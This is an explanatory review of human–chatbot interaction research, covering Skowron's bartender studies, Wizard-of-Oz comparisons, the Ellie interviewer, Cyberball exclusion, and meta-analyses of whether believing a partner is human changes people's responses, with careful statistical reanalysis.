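The two bartender studies produced almost opposite patterns. The program's manner changed how people rated the conversation but not how much they wrote, while its subject matter changed how much they wrote but not their ratings. Message length is therefore a poor substitute for asking people how they feel. A designer who saw only that customers were typing more and faster might think they were happier with the chatbot, when they were doing so because they had something to complain about.

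### Two minutes with a rude stranger

The profile study suggests that pleasant programs make people feel better and unpleasant ones make them feel worse. The ratings were reversed when Skowron's team tried the neutral and hostile versions in a different setting, although the team had expected the same pattern.

The researchers dropped the bartender role and asked 48 students at Jacobs University in Bremen, Germany, to chat with each version for two minutes as if they were trying to get acquainted. None of the versions was friendly, and a photograph of a man's face, edited to look artificial, represented each one.

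In the sample conversations that Skowron and colleagues print, the neutral version of the chatbot asks a student where they come from, moves on to favourite foods and makes remarks such as "interesting comparison" and "indeed it is so". The hostile version opens with "you look so underage!" When the student says they are from Germany, it calls this pathetic and says there is nothing interesting there.

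| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Neutral version | Hostile version |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed the conversation | 3.63 | 5.17 |
| Felt a positive emotional change | 4.37 | 5.78 |
| Felt a negative emotional change | 5.30 | 3.65 |
| Would talk to it again | 4.22 | 5.67 |
| Found it trustworthy | 4.13 | 5.39 |

The students rated the two versions about the same for emotional connection, realism and coherence. The higher rating for trust is particularly surprising, but it is weak evidence that they would have acted on the hostile program's advice, because they did not have to rely on the program for anything.

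Their wording still matched the program's intended tone. They wrote fewer positive messages to the hostile version than to the neutral one. People in the profile study had likewise written less positively to the hostile bartender than to the friendly one. The wording and the ratings, which had agreed before, now showed opposite effects.

One of the sample conversations shows how this could happen. When the program said there was nothing interesting in Germany, the student agreed, "True! Just rain and racist people". This reply would get a negative sentiment score, but it also reads like someone enjoying a cynical joke prompted by the program's remark.

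Skowron and colleagues considered several explanations and tested some of them, including that the hostile version was not rude, or was funny as well as rude. They showed 34 people pairs of the conversations and asked which program seemed ruder, funnier and more like a human. These readers found the hostile version clearly ruder, but neither funnier nor more human. This counts against the idea that its jokes were better, although people who were teased themselves may have reacted differently from these readers.

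The researchers also tested whether the students had tolerated the hostile version because its face looked like one of their own group. The original participants and faces were all white, so the researchers repeated the experiment with about 20 white participants and pictures of South Asian faces, expecting less tolerance. Participants still preferred the hostile version, and the ratings did not change significantly, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest difference.

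They also suggest that the situation mattered. A customer has some reason to be annoyed when a bartender insults them instead of serving them, but a stranger in a chat has no such duties. The chats were also much shorter, with about 7 messages from the program instead of 18. A few provocative remarks may be more entertaining than a series of bland ones, but may become tiresome if they go on. The novelty of a rude machine may have helped as well. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. They changed the program's role and the length of the conversation at the same time, used a different group of people, and did not compare familiar users with new ones.

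The explanation most relevant to people who know they are talking to a machine is that the students took no offence because they knew nobody meant the insults. Skowron and colleagues point to bargaining games, in which people accept unfair offers from a computer more readily than from a human. Knowing that the partner is a machine might let people treat an insult as a game. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the people in the profile study also knew they were talking to a machine, and the hostile bartender made them feel worse. At most, knowing makes it possible to enjoy the rudeness, and something else about the situation determines whether people do.

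Another possibility, which the paper does not discuss, is that the labels for the two versions were accidentally swapped in the questionnaire data. In the repeat with different faces, participants rated the hostile version as much friendlier than the neutral one (5.76 against 3.33) and the neutral version as ruder (5.05 against 3.00). Participants might have enjoyed being insulted, but that would not easily explain why they found the insults less rude than questions about favourite foods. Swapped labels would produce this pattern, though they would not affect the text analysis if it used the chat records directly. Nothing in the paper shows that such a mistake happened, and participants may have meant something unusual by "rude". But the second experiment used much the same set-up as the first, so getting the same result again does not rule out a swap.

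Either way, people reported different feelings after talking to two versions of a chatbot they knew was a machine, though the direction of the effect remains uncertain. The result gives reason to doubt that a hostile chatbot always makes people feel worse. But it would be unwise to conclude that people prefer hostile chatbots without a new experiment in which the same people talk to them in different roles and for different lengths of time.

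### Left out by the bartender

People can also be hurt by a lack of attention. Psychologists have found that people react strongly when two others leave them out of a conversation or a game, and have compared reactions to partners labelled as humans and as computers. Skowron's team tested a milder kind of exclusion, by a single partner that everyone knew was a machine.

The researchers recruited 85 students at the same university and put them, two at a time, in 15-minute online chats with the bartender. They took each pair to the experiment rooms together and had them use their real first names, so that each student knew the other was a person. Both also knew that the bartender was a program.

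The software picked one student at random to receive most of its attention. It answered everything this student said, asked questions and commented on the answers. It gave the other student short replies such as "yes", "perhaps" or "hmm", and never started a conversation with them. It sometimes passed the other student's questions on to the favoured student, saying that they might have a really good answer. After the other student's first few messages, it also had a one in ten chance of not replying.

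The students whom the bartender neglected noticed this, and were far more likely than the others to say that it paid attention to their partner (*d* of about 2). But this was the only significant difference among 24 ratings of the bartender, the other student and the conversation. The neglected students did not report worse feelings or rate the bartender as less enjoyable to talk to. Both groups reported much more positive than negative emotional change.

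With about 42 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and perhaps a medium-sized one. The exclusion was also gentle, since the bartender still served drinks to the neglected student and answered most of their questions. Above all, the student had a real person to talk to for the whole 15 minutes. Someone who has good company may not care much whether the bartender takes an interest in them, and this could well be true of a human bartender too.

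Unexpectedly, the favoured students wrote more negatively than the neglected ones, with a *d* of about 0.7 or 1.0 depending on which version of the software scored the messages. Skowron and colleagues suggest that the bartender's behaviour may have subtly changed how the favoured student wrote to the neglected one.

The bartender's questions are another possible explanation. In the conversation printed in the paper, the bartender asks the favoured student, who comes from Colombia, whether she misses home, and she says yes, because her family is there. The neglected student gets no questions like that, and mostly orders water and says thank you. If this happened often, the favoured students would have had more chances to mention something sad, however they felt about being favoured. The researchers did not test either explanation.

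Skowron and colleagues take the lack of distress as a sign that people may be less annoyed by unfair treatment from a machine than from a human. They suggest that machines might be useful for delivering criticism, because people would react less defensively. The comparison with humans relies on other researchers' experiments, in which people did the excluding but much else was different too. Skowron's team had no group of students who believed the bartender was a person.

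## Does a chatbot do as well as a hidden human operator?

Software wrote all of the bartender's lines in the experiments described so far, so those experiments cannot show whether a person in the same role would have moved people more. Skowron's team had tested this in an earlier experiment, in which a person secretly wrote the lines in half of the conversations.

### Why researchers hide a person

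*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) traces the term "Wizard of Oz" to J. F. Kelley, who introduced it around 1980 in doctoral research on computer interfaces that used ordinary language. Others had already run similar experiments.

The method began as a practical way to help build programs that converse. Designers need examples of how people talk to such a program, but they can't collect them from a program that doesn't exist yet, so a hidden person can play its part.

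*Wizard of Oz Experiments for a Companion Dialogue System*, by Webb, Benyon and colleagues, describes how they used a hidden operator to simulate a "companion" that would ask people about their day at work. The operator had to follow rules that a computer might later use. The operator counted each piece of good news as +1 and each piece of bad news as −1, then added them up. Under the "empathy" rule, the operator matched the overall mood, ignoring any bad news if the total was positive.

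In the paper's example of how this can fail, a user has had a good day and a pretty good meeting, then learned that they would lose their job. The total is +1, and the reply says the companion is glad the meeting went well. Webb and colleagues collected only 20 conversations, based on invented scenarios, so these provide little evidence about how users felt. But they had already concluded that a companion would need to understand what people said much better than this. Their example also shows that a hidden operator is not always a good measure of how well a human would do, because a person who has to follow a program's rules will make the same mistakes as the program.

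The other reason to hide a person is to set such a standard. If everyone believes they are talking to a machine, but a person writes some of the replies, any difference in how people react must come from the replies themselves and not from what people think their partner is.

### The virtual bartender and its human double

Skowron and colleagues had 35 people chat with the bartender in a 3D virtual bar. Each participant controlled a figure that walked up to the counter. If the participant took a long time to type, the bartender cleaned dishes. The participants wrote in English, which was not their first language.

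Each person had four five-minute conversations in random order. The program wrote the bartender's lines in two of them, and a hidden operator typed freely in the other two. The bartender's face showed emotions in one of the program's conversations and one of the operator's, and stayed blank in the rest. The program delayed its replies to simulate thinking and typing, so that its speed would not reveal that it was a program.

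The operator had instructions to be realistic and coherent, and to avoid unusual humour or eloquence (Skowron and colleagues, 2017). The operator also practised beforehand so that their behaviour would be consistent.

After each conversation, participants answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Program | Hidden operator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the conversation realistic | 4.09 | 4.07 | 0.02 |
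| Enjoyed chatting | 3.97 | 3.83 | 0.14 |
| Felt an emotional connection | 3.47 | 3.53 | −0.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Skowron and colleagues concluded that the program's ratings "match" the operator's.

The participants seem to have believed throughout that they were talking to a machine. *Impact Study of Nonverbal Facial Cues on Spontaneous Chatting with Virtual Humans* (Gobron, Ahn and colleagues, 2013) apparently describes the same experiment, though it reports 40 participants. All the participants were surprised to learn that a person had written half of the conversations, and some were shocked. Two had complained about the machine's "unrealistic conversational algorithm" when referring to the human.

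### Does "no significant difference" mean "equal"?

A chatbot does not necessarily do as well as a hidden human operator, since a study of 35 people can easily miss a modest difference. The range of true differences that would fit the results is more useful. The paper does not give this range, but it gives enough information to work out its minimum width for enjoyment.

Skowron and colleagues report a test statistic called F, which was below 0.50. When an experiment compares two conditions, F is the square of a simple ratio:

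F = (difference ÷ standard error)²

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with other people. Since F is below 0.50, the ratio of the difference to its standard error must be below the square root of 0.50, or about 0.71. The difference is 0.14, so the standard error must be at least 0.14 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.20.

For 35 people, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.03 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. The smallest standard error that fits the reported F is 0.20, so the interval extends at least 0.40 each way, from −0.26 to 0.54, and may well be wider.

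So people may have enjoyed the operator's conversation about a quarter of a point more, or the program's about half a point more. The ratings had a spread of about 1.2 points, so *d* ranges from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. The experiment makes a very large advantage for the operator unlikely, but a small one would fit the results.

The same calculation doesn't work for emotional connection, because the difference is so close to zero that almost any standard error would give a low F. But people's ratings of connection varied about as much as their ratings of enjoyment, so the standard error is probably similar. If it was also about 0.20, the interval would run from roughly −0.5 to 0.3.

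To show that two partners are equivalent, researchers need to decide in advance how big a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. This evidence probably supports calling the bartender and the operator equal if only a difference of a full point matters, but not if a quarter of a point does.

Skowron and colleagues also report that ratings of the program and the operator correlated at 0.97 for realism, 0.95 for enjoyment and 0.96 for connection. These correlations don't show that the two received equal average ratings. If everyone had rated the operator exactly one point higher than the program, the correlation would have been 1, the highest possible value.

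These correlations also seem to compare two sorted lists of scores, rather than each person's rating of the program with the same person's rating of the operator. The paper lists how many times participants gave each score. Sorting the 70 ratings of the program from lowest to highest, doing the same for the operator, and correlating the two lists gives exactly 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96. Sorting guarantees a high correlation between any two lists with a similar distribution, even if each person's ratings of the program and the operator are unrelated.

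The reported F supports this reading. If individuals had rated the two partners so consistently, the standard error would have been so small that even a difference of 0.14 would have produced an F of about 4.7 or more. The correlations therefore show that the two sets of ratings had similar spreads, which is already clear from the averages and counts.

### An emotional program and a restrained human

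The averages may also be similar because opposite differences cancel out. Gobron and colleagues report that people felt more connection with the program than with the operator when the bartender's face was blank (49 per cent against 42 per cent of the scale), but less when the face showed emotions (46 per cent against 53 per cent). Averaged over both kinds of face, each partner scored 47.5 per cent.

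Gobron and colleagues write that participants liked the operator slightly better overall, by about 5 per cent, but their figures show this only for the expressive face. They suggest that the program did well with a blank face because it could not talk about itself, and so always turned the conversation back to the user. ELIZA used the same technique. The explanation is plausible, but each of these averages has a standard error of three or four percentage points, so the whole pattern could be due to chance.

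The program and the operator also wrote differently. Skowron and colleagues found that the program's lines were both more positive and more negative than the operator's and contained more words about work, home, money, religion and death. The program had been built to show an interest in people's feelings and concerns, while the operator had been told not to be especially funny or eloquent. According to Gobron and colleagues, the operator also had to use simple sentences and could not bring in information from outside the conversation.

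These restrictions made sense for testing the program, because a brilliant operator might have made participants suspicious. But they also made the human operator easier to match. A warm, witty operator with stories to tell might have done much better. The program may have made up for its poor understanding by being more emotional, and we can't tell from the experiment how it would have done without that advantage.

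When people believed they were talking to a machine, they reported about as much connection with a program built from word lists and rules as with a restrained human. In both cases the connection was moderate, close to the middle of the scale. What people felt did not seem to depend on a person understanding them, at least in a five-minute conversation at a bar.

None of the participants believed they were talking to a human, so the comparison can't show the effect of that belief. They may have rated both partners by the standards they had for machines. A realism score of 4 could mean "fairly realistic for a program", and the same words might have scored much higher or lower if participants had thought a person was typing them.

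### An interviewer who asks about trauma

In a larger study, a hidden operator did better than the program. *SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes Ellie, an animated woman on a screen who interviews people about their lives and looks for signs of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. People answer aloud as Ellie moves from small talk to subjects such as sleep.

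In the first version, two hidden people controlled Ellie, one choosing what she said and the other her nods and facial expressions, because one person could not manage both. Ellie had 191 recorded lines, including questions, "uh huh", "I'm sorry" and "wow!". The researchers then studied the operators' choices and built a version that ran by itself. They told both groups that Ellie was a computer.

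| Average score | Hidden operators (140 people) | Program (91 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport with Ellie (total score) | 80.71 | 75.43 |
| "Ellie was a good listener" (1 to 5) | 4.10 | 3.56 |
| Willing to share information with Ellie (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.07 |
| Felt comfortable sharing information (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 3.80 |

The difference in rapport, the feeling of being in tune with someone, had a *d* of 0.44, with a plausible range of about 0.2 to 0.7. The *d* for being a good listener was 0.61. The differences in willingness and comfort were not significant.

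Unlike the bartender's operator, Ellie's operators could not write their own lines. Their main advantage over the program was choosing the right line at the right moment. The program asked people to go on based mostly on how long they had been speaking, whereas the operators could tell when someone had more to say. The program never said "wow!" because the researchers found that judging when surprise was appropriate required a deep understanding of the conversation. People seem to have noticed the difference, even though they attributed all the responses to a computer.

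But the comparison was not randomised. The two versions came from different stages of the project, and the people who met the automatic Ellie were about four years older on average. Speech recognition errors and other technical faults may also have mattered more than any lack of human judgement. *It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, varied what people believed about Ellie separately from who controlled her. The actual controller affected only how usable people found the system, but the paper did not report a measure of rapport.

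The researchers had also carried out 120 interviews face to face. Rapport in these averaged 74.42, about the same as with the automatic Ellie and lower than when the same interviewers controlled Ellie. This is surprising because the interviewers had far more freedom in person. DeVault and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable telling sensitive things to a computer. However, the interviews differed in nearly everything else, including whether another person was in the room.

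A hidden operator also raises an ethical problem in this kind of interview. People who told Ellie about the worst events of their lives did not know that anyone was there, so they could not ask for privacy, as Weizenbaum's secretary did when she asked him to leave the room.

Three differences explain why the human did better here but not at the bar. The interviews were longer and more personal, which gave a good listener more opportunity to stand out. The sample was also much bigger. Finally, the bartender program could show plenty of emotion while the human operator held back, whereas Ellie's operators had a wider range of reactions than the program did.

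People may also respond differently to a hidden human in ways that a few ratings don't measure. In *Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System*, Thomason and Litman (2013) kept people's beliefs about a spoken dialogue system the same and varied only whether a hidden person helped run it. Users' words and the sound of their speech differed between the two conditions.

*Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (2024) compared an autonomous robot with one that a person operated. When the robot's job was to listen attentively, people spoke faster and for longer at a time with the human-operated robot, and laughed more (4.00 per cent against 2.40 per cent on the study's measure). In job interviews, they also spoke faster with the human-operated robot, but for shorter stretches. More speech therefore does not always mean a better conversation,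 and laughter is probably a better sign that people were enjoying themselves.

### What language models have changed

Researchers mostly no longer need a hidden person to imitate a fluent chatbot, because they can use a language model and instruct it to be friendly, neutral or hostile. They can also truthfully tell participants that they are talking to a machine.

A language model can even take over the operator's job. In *On LLM Wizards* (2024), a model played a chat partner who talked to people about electric cars. People rated it an average of 4.40 out of 5 for rapport and 4.42 for conversation quality. Many realised it was a bot because it typed too fast, not because of what it wrote. These ratings can't be compared directly with the bartender's, since the questions and the task were different, and they don't show how well a human would have done in the same role.

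Some researchers still use hidden people for more control than a language model allows. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made moral decisions alongside what they thought was an independent AI system but was actually a hidden assistant playing recorded messages in a robotic voice. Some messages gave a short philosophical reason for the decision. A real model could easily have produced such reasons, but its wording and response time might have varied between participants.

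Human operators also remain useful for robots, which need more than fluent text. But an operator can only do what the controls allow, just as Ellie's operators could only express as much sympathy as their 191 lines allowed. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) examines how the choice of controls shapes the interaction. A human benchmark measured with one set of controls may therefore not hold for another.

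To find out whether a text chatbot does as well as a person, researchers still need human replies, but it has become harder to hide that a person is writing them. The bartender's program had to slow down to pass for the same partner as its operator. Many participants now know how quickly a language model can produce several paragraphs, so someone who takes a minute to type two sentences won't seem much like one. Researchers can slow the model down to match, but some participants may then suspect that both partners are human.

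## Before language models, did believing in a human partner change the response?

Label experiments vary only what participants believe about their partner, whereas the experiments with the bartender and Ellie varied only who was really choosing the words. Researchers ran many label experiments before language models could hold a conversation, using animated characters, recorded voices and hidden typists.

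Two theories predicted different results. Reeves and Nass thought that people respond automatically to social cues such as language, so believing that a partner is human should hardly change the response. The psychologist Jim Blascovich thought this belief should matter a good deal. His Threshold Model of Social Influence holds that people always respond socially to a character if they believe a human controls it, but if they believe a program does, they respond socially only when it behaves realistically enough. A stiff, staring figure could therefore embarrass someone who thinks a person is behind it, but not someone who knows it is software. In *It doesn't matter what you are!*, von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) set out to test this model, among other theories.

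### Telling a "chatbot" about a worry

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published the experiment closest to ordinary chatbot use. Ho describes it in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, and *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that it had 98 participants.

The researchers randomly assigned people to talk online about either their schedule for the day or a concern and how they felt about it. They also led each person, at random, to expect either a chatbot or a human partner. A person wrote the replies in every conversation, because chatbots at the time could not respond well to someone's feelings.

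People who had talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer towards their partner afterwards than people who had talked about their schedule. Ho reports that these effects were equally large whether people were told their partner was a chatbot or a person, and that people disclosed just as much to the supposed chatbot.

Since everyone had a chat and only some of them talked about their feelings, this is good evidence that people who believe they are talking to a machine can feel better for it. But it doesn't show that a chatbot of 2018 would have helped as much as a person, because the people in the "chatbot" group were reading a human's replies. Ho makes the same point. (Researchers have since run similar comparisons with replies from language models.)

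It also takes more people than one might expect to show that two benefits are the same. The benefit here is itself a difference, between people who talked about their feelings and people who talked about their schedule. The question is whether that difference was bigger with a supposed human. Suppose that the 98 people split evenly into four groups of about 25, and measure everything in units of the spread. Each group's average then has a standard error of 1 ÷ √25, or 0.2. The comparison uses all four averages, so its standard error is

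√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.4

and the plausible range extends about 0.8 on either side of the result. Even if the two benefits had come out exactly equal, believing in a human might really have added a large benefit, or removed one. The simpler comparison, between everyone with one label and everyone with the other, is more precise, with a range of about 0.4 on either side.

Ho's dissertation, *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions* (2018), varied both the label and whether the replies validated or dismissed what people said about their troubles. People's immediate reactions depended on the kind of reply and not on the label, but the label affected how much they disclosed and how they felt later. In the *Public Health Post* article, Ho adds that a chatbot partner may be more distracting in some conversations, and ultimately worse than a human one.

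A questionnaire given right after a chat could therefore miss part of the label's effect. A kind reply may soothe people immediately whoever sends it, but its later benefit may depend on whether they think someone cares. Ho's results are compatible with this explanation but do not test it.

### An interviewer with nobody watching

People may sometimes prefer that no human is involved. Gratch and colleagues cite earlier research in which people revealed more on computer forms than by traditional methods, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. A form removes both the presence of another person and the belief that someone is judging the answers as they come, either of which could cause embarrassment. Gratch's team used Ellie, the animated interviewer, to test the effect of the belief alone.

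Each participant was alone in the room while talking to Ellie. The experimenters told some participants that artificial intelligence was choosing her responses. They told the others that Ellie was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing her responses from a set of recordings. A hidden operator actually ran some of the interviews and software ran the rest, regardless of what the participants had been told.

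| Average total score | Told "a computer" | Told "a human" |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged by the interviewer | 16.54 | 18.61 |
| Trying to make a good impression | 56.29 | 59.76 |

People who thought a computer controlled Ellie were less afraid of being judged and did less to look good. The second result is useful because the questionnaire measured it indirectly, so participants were less likely to guess what the researchers were looking for. It asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I never regret my decisions", which few people could honestly accept.

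Gratch and colleagues give a *d* of 0.75 for fear of judgement, but this doesn't fit their other figures. For two groups of about the same size, *d* is roughly twice the square root of F divided by the degrees of freedom, a number slightly smaller than the number of people. They report an F of 4.90 with 130 degrees of freedom:

*d* ≈ 2 × √(4.90 ÷ 130) ≈ 0.39

The averages and standard errors in the paper's table give nearly the same result, so the effect was small to medium, with a plausible range of about 0.05 to 0.7. The effect on impression management was about as large.

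Many participants also did not believe or remember what the experimenters told them. The team recruited 239 people and dropped 21 because the hidden operator had found out which label they had received. When the rest were asked whether a human or a computer had controlled Ellie, about 64 of them, or nearly three in ten, answered incorrectly. The team dropped them too, which left 154. As in any experiment that excludes people this way, the two remaining groups are no longer quite random.

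The "human" in this experiment was also an unusual partner, a stranger who listened from another room and couldn't speak freely. One participant complained about the listeners, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." People might react differently to a doctor or a friend who took part openly. The experiment is better evidence that people dislike an unseen audience than that they prefer talking to machines.

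Gale Lucas, a member of the team, also led a journal article that seems to describe the same experiment. Lucas and colleagues report that people showed more sadness when they thought Ellie was automated. They may not have felt sadder, because someone talking about a painful memory may hold back tears in front of a stranger but cry when nobody seems to be watching.

Everyone in Gratch's experiment talked to the same virtual human, and the participants were adults who had answered a Craigslist advertisement. MD+DI (2014), a trade magazine for medical device makers, misdescribed the experiment when it reported that patients were more honest with a virtual human than with "the real thing".

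Other researchers have not found the same advantage. In the study that PsyPost covered, people opened up more to a chatbot when it was introduced as human. In *Digital Confessions*, 286 people rated their disclosures as equally intimate whether their partner was a human or a chatbot. The findings may differ because people hold back when they expect a human to watch them but open up when they expect one to talk with them.

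### The listener who nodded

Von der Pütten and colleagues recruited 83 people in the Los Angeles area to answer three increasingly personal questions from an animated woman on a screen, the last about the biggest disappointment of their life. The experimenters told half of them that the woman was a computer program and the others that she copied the head and body movements of another participant in a different room. In fact everyone met the same character, with the same recorded questions. She nodded as people talked for about half of each group, and for the rest she blinked and breathed but never nodded.

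The nodding made more difference than the label. People used 226 words on average when she nodded and 119 when she did not, and they felt more strongly that they and she were aware of each other. They also found her weaker and more naive, perhaps because she nodded at everything they said.

People's beliefs about her significantly affected only one of the 20 measures in the main analysis. Those who thought she was a program reported feeling more scared and ashamed afterwards (*d* of about 0.5). This is almost the opposite of what Gratch's team later found with Ellie, but it may well be due to chance, since a researcher who tests 20 measures at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect one false positive on average. One of the three effects of nodding could likewise be due to chance, though the effect on the number of words is the least likely to be.

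Von der Pütten and colleagues concluded that a character's behaviour matters and that it barely matters whether people think a person controls it. This is evidence against Blascovich's model, which predicts a weaker response from one group, the people who met a program that did not nod. The researchers found no sign of this. But each of the four groups had only about 20 people, so by the calculation used above for Ho's experiment, the plausible range would extend nearly 0.9 on either side. The researchers could reliably have detected the predicted effect only if it were very large.

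A follow-up study, *Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues, 2012), combined the two labels with either a text chat or an animated character. Again, the partner's human-like cues mattered more than the label.

Believing that a partner is human sometimes changes how people behave but not how they say they feel. In Aharoni and Fridlund's interviews, participants heard the same recorded voice whether they believed the interviewer was a human or a computer. According to von der Pütten and colleagues, those who believed the interviewer was human smiled more and used more sounds to fill silences. Yet they rated the interviewer about the same as the others did, and their reported emotional state was no different.

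### Exclusion from a ball game

Being ignored by the bartender caused the student no measurable distress, but the student still had someone else to talk to. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, used a harsher kind of exclusion. Their participants played Cyberball, an on-screen game of catch in which the other players start throwing the ball only to each other.

Earlier experiments had found that even a short period of exclusion lowers people's ratings of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence, although they never meet the other players. Zadro and colleagues looked for a form of exclusion so mild that it would no longer hurt. In their first study, they convinced some participants that they were playing against a computer, but exclusion lowered these people's ratings about as much as it did for people who thought the other players were human.

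In their second study, Zadro and colleagues told some participants that the other players, whether humans or a computer, were following a script, and told others that the players were deciding for themselves. Players following a script were not choosing to reject anyone when they withheld the ball, but exclusion was still about as unpleasant as before. The researchers took this as strong evidence for a primitive, automatic sensitivity to the slightest hint of exclusion.

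The four ratings don't support this conclusion equally well. Someone who never gets the ball has less control over the game whether a person or a computer excludes them, so a lower rating for control may simply be accurate. It is harder to explain this way why being excluded by a computer would lower someone's self-esteem. Being left out by software may also be frustrating in the way a broken vending machine is, but people don't usually say that this kind of frustration makes their existence feel less meaningful.

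Cyberball experiments are strong evidence that people can respond emotionally to something they believe is a machine. They are also evidence that people respond about as strongly as they do to humans, at least when the experience is unpleasant and the partner does almost nothing. Without conversation, players have little to interpret about the partner, so being told it is a human or a machine may matter less.

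### Single studies and pooled results

Von der Pütten and colleagues describe other label experiments, which gave mixed results. Nowak and Biocca (2003) found that the label had no effect on how socially present a partner seemed, while Guadagno and colleagues (2007) found that a supposed human seemed more present. Hoyt, Blascovich and Swinth (2003) asked people to do tasks in front of virtual characters. A real audience often makes people worse at unfamiliar tasks and better at well-practised ones. People who thought humans controlled the characters did worse at an unfamiliar task, but they did not do better at a well-practised one.

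Believing that a partner is human may also help people learn. In *Learning from Avatars and Agents in Virtual Reality Environments*, Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz reported three studies in which people read about how fever works. They put their conclusion in the subtitle, "Mere Belief in Social Action Improves Complex Learning".

A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, can show whether there is a pattern in mixed results like these. *Avatars versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis that compared characters controlled by a human (avatars) with characters controlled by software (agents). Avatars had a stronger social influence than agents, according to the summary in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025).

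This result and that of von der Pütten and colleagues can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose that believing a partner is human strengthens a response, with a *d* of 0.3, and that researchers test this with 40 people in each group. The standard error of *d* is then about √(2 ÷ 40), or 0.22. An observed difference must be nearly twice that, about 0.44, to be statistically significant, which is well above the true difference of 0.3. Only about a quarter of such experiments would find a significant difference. In the other three quarters, researchers would report that the label made no difference, even if they had made no mistakes.

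Each of these experiments is too small to detect the difference on its own, but 20 of them combined are large enough. The standard error falls to 0.22 ÷ √20, or about 0.05, so the plausible range runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 and clearly excludes zero. The range will be wider if the true effect varies from one experiment to another.

The average also depends on which outcomes it combines. Zhou and colleagues criticise the earlier meta-analysis for pooling outcomes as different as people's opinions of a partner, their feelings, their performance and their bodily reactions into one measure of "social influence". The label might affect some of these but not others.

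Felnhofer, Knaust and colleagues (2023) combined 20 virtual-reality experiments, with 911 participants in total, and analysed three kinds of response separately. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same as *d*. Participants felt more social presence with partners labelled as human (0.65) and evaluated them more favourably (0.30), but the label had no detectable effect on how participants behaved towards them.

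The figure for presence looks large, but we would expect part of it just from people answering accurately. Questionnaires on social presence often ask whether it felt as if another person was there. Someone who knows that the character is a program has good reason to give a lower score, however moved they were. The difference in evaluation is smaller but more informative, because a program can be just as pleasant as a person.

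Felnhofer and colleagues also found that the label affected presence less in negative tasks than in neutral ones, and affected evaluation more in positive tasks than in neutral or mixed ones. The finding on negative tasks fits the Cyberball result, in which an unpleasant experience hurt people with either label. But these patterns are tentative, because only 20 experiments were divided between the kinds of task.

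Zhou's team analysed 23 kinds of response separately, using 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024 in which the machine performed as well as the human. The rows most relevant to feelings and disclosure are below. A negative number means a lower score with a machine.

| Response | Average difference (*g*) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable the partner was | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
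| How socially present the partner seemed | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| How pleasant people's own feelings were | −0.23 | −0.57 to 0.12 |
| Rapport, empathy and similar qualities in the partner | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.09 |
| How much people disclosed | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the last three as generally similar for machines and humans. That is reasonable for disclosure, where the range excludes anything much larger than a small difference. For people's own feelings it is too generous, as the range includes both a medium-sized disadvantage for machines and no disadvantage at all, and the researchers themselves call the evidence ambiguous. Two decades of experiments had not settled whether people feel as good after dealing with a machine as after dealing with a person. (The clearest gap in the review was in how generously people treated their partner, for example when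 sharing money in games.)

In some of these studies, the human and the machine differed in appearance as well as in label. Machines were clearly less likeable than humans when the two looked different (−0.54), but hardly less likeable when they looked the same (−0.06). Part of the apparent dislike of machines may be a dislike of how robots and animated figures look.

In other studies, people only read a description of a partner and imagined the meeting. They expected much less rapport, empathy and similar qualities from a machine than from a person (−0.71). In studies where people interacted with a partner, the difference disappeared (0.08). The two kinds of study also differed in other ways, such as which qualities the researchers asked about. But people's predictions of how they would feel about a machine seem to be a poor guide to how they respond to one.

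Participants who doubt what they are told about their partner also pull these averages towards zero. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (2026), researchers asked people how far they agreed that they had chatted with a machine. The average was 5.92 in the chatbot group, 5.12 in the group that was supposed to be communicating with a human through a computer, and 3.10 among people who had met a human face to face. Comparing the first two groups therefore mostly compares people who all believed they had chatted with a machine.

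The interviews with Ellie are consistent with the finding by Fox and colleagues, even though the machine label helped there. People who thought a human was listening were more afraid of being judged and tried harder to make a good impression, so the supposed human did influence them more, but not in a way the interviewers wanted. A weaker social response can help when the aim is to get someone to admit how much they drink, but it can be a disadvantage when the aim is to comfort them.

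## How much does an AI label take away from a language model's words?

Researchers can collect replies from people and language models, then label each reply, truthfully or falsely, as human or AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) did this in *AI can help people feel heard*, a study that many later researchers have built on or disputed.

Researchers asked 540 people to record a description of a complicated situation in their lives. Some got a reply from another participant, who had been instructed to make them feel understood, and the others got a reply of about the same length from Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat. Bing's reply to a mother who was wondering whether to send her son to live with his father included the words "You are not a failure as a mom". In the last stage, 456 people read their replies, each labeled as coming from either a person or Bing. They rated from 1 to 7 how much the reply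 made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

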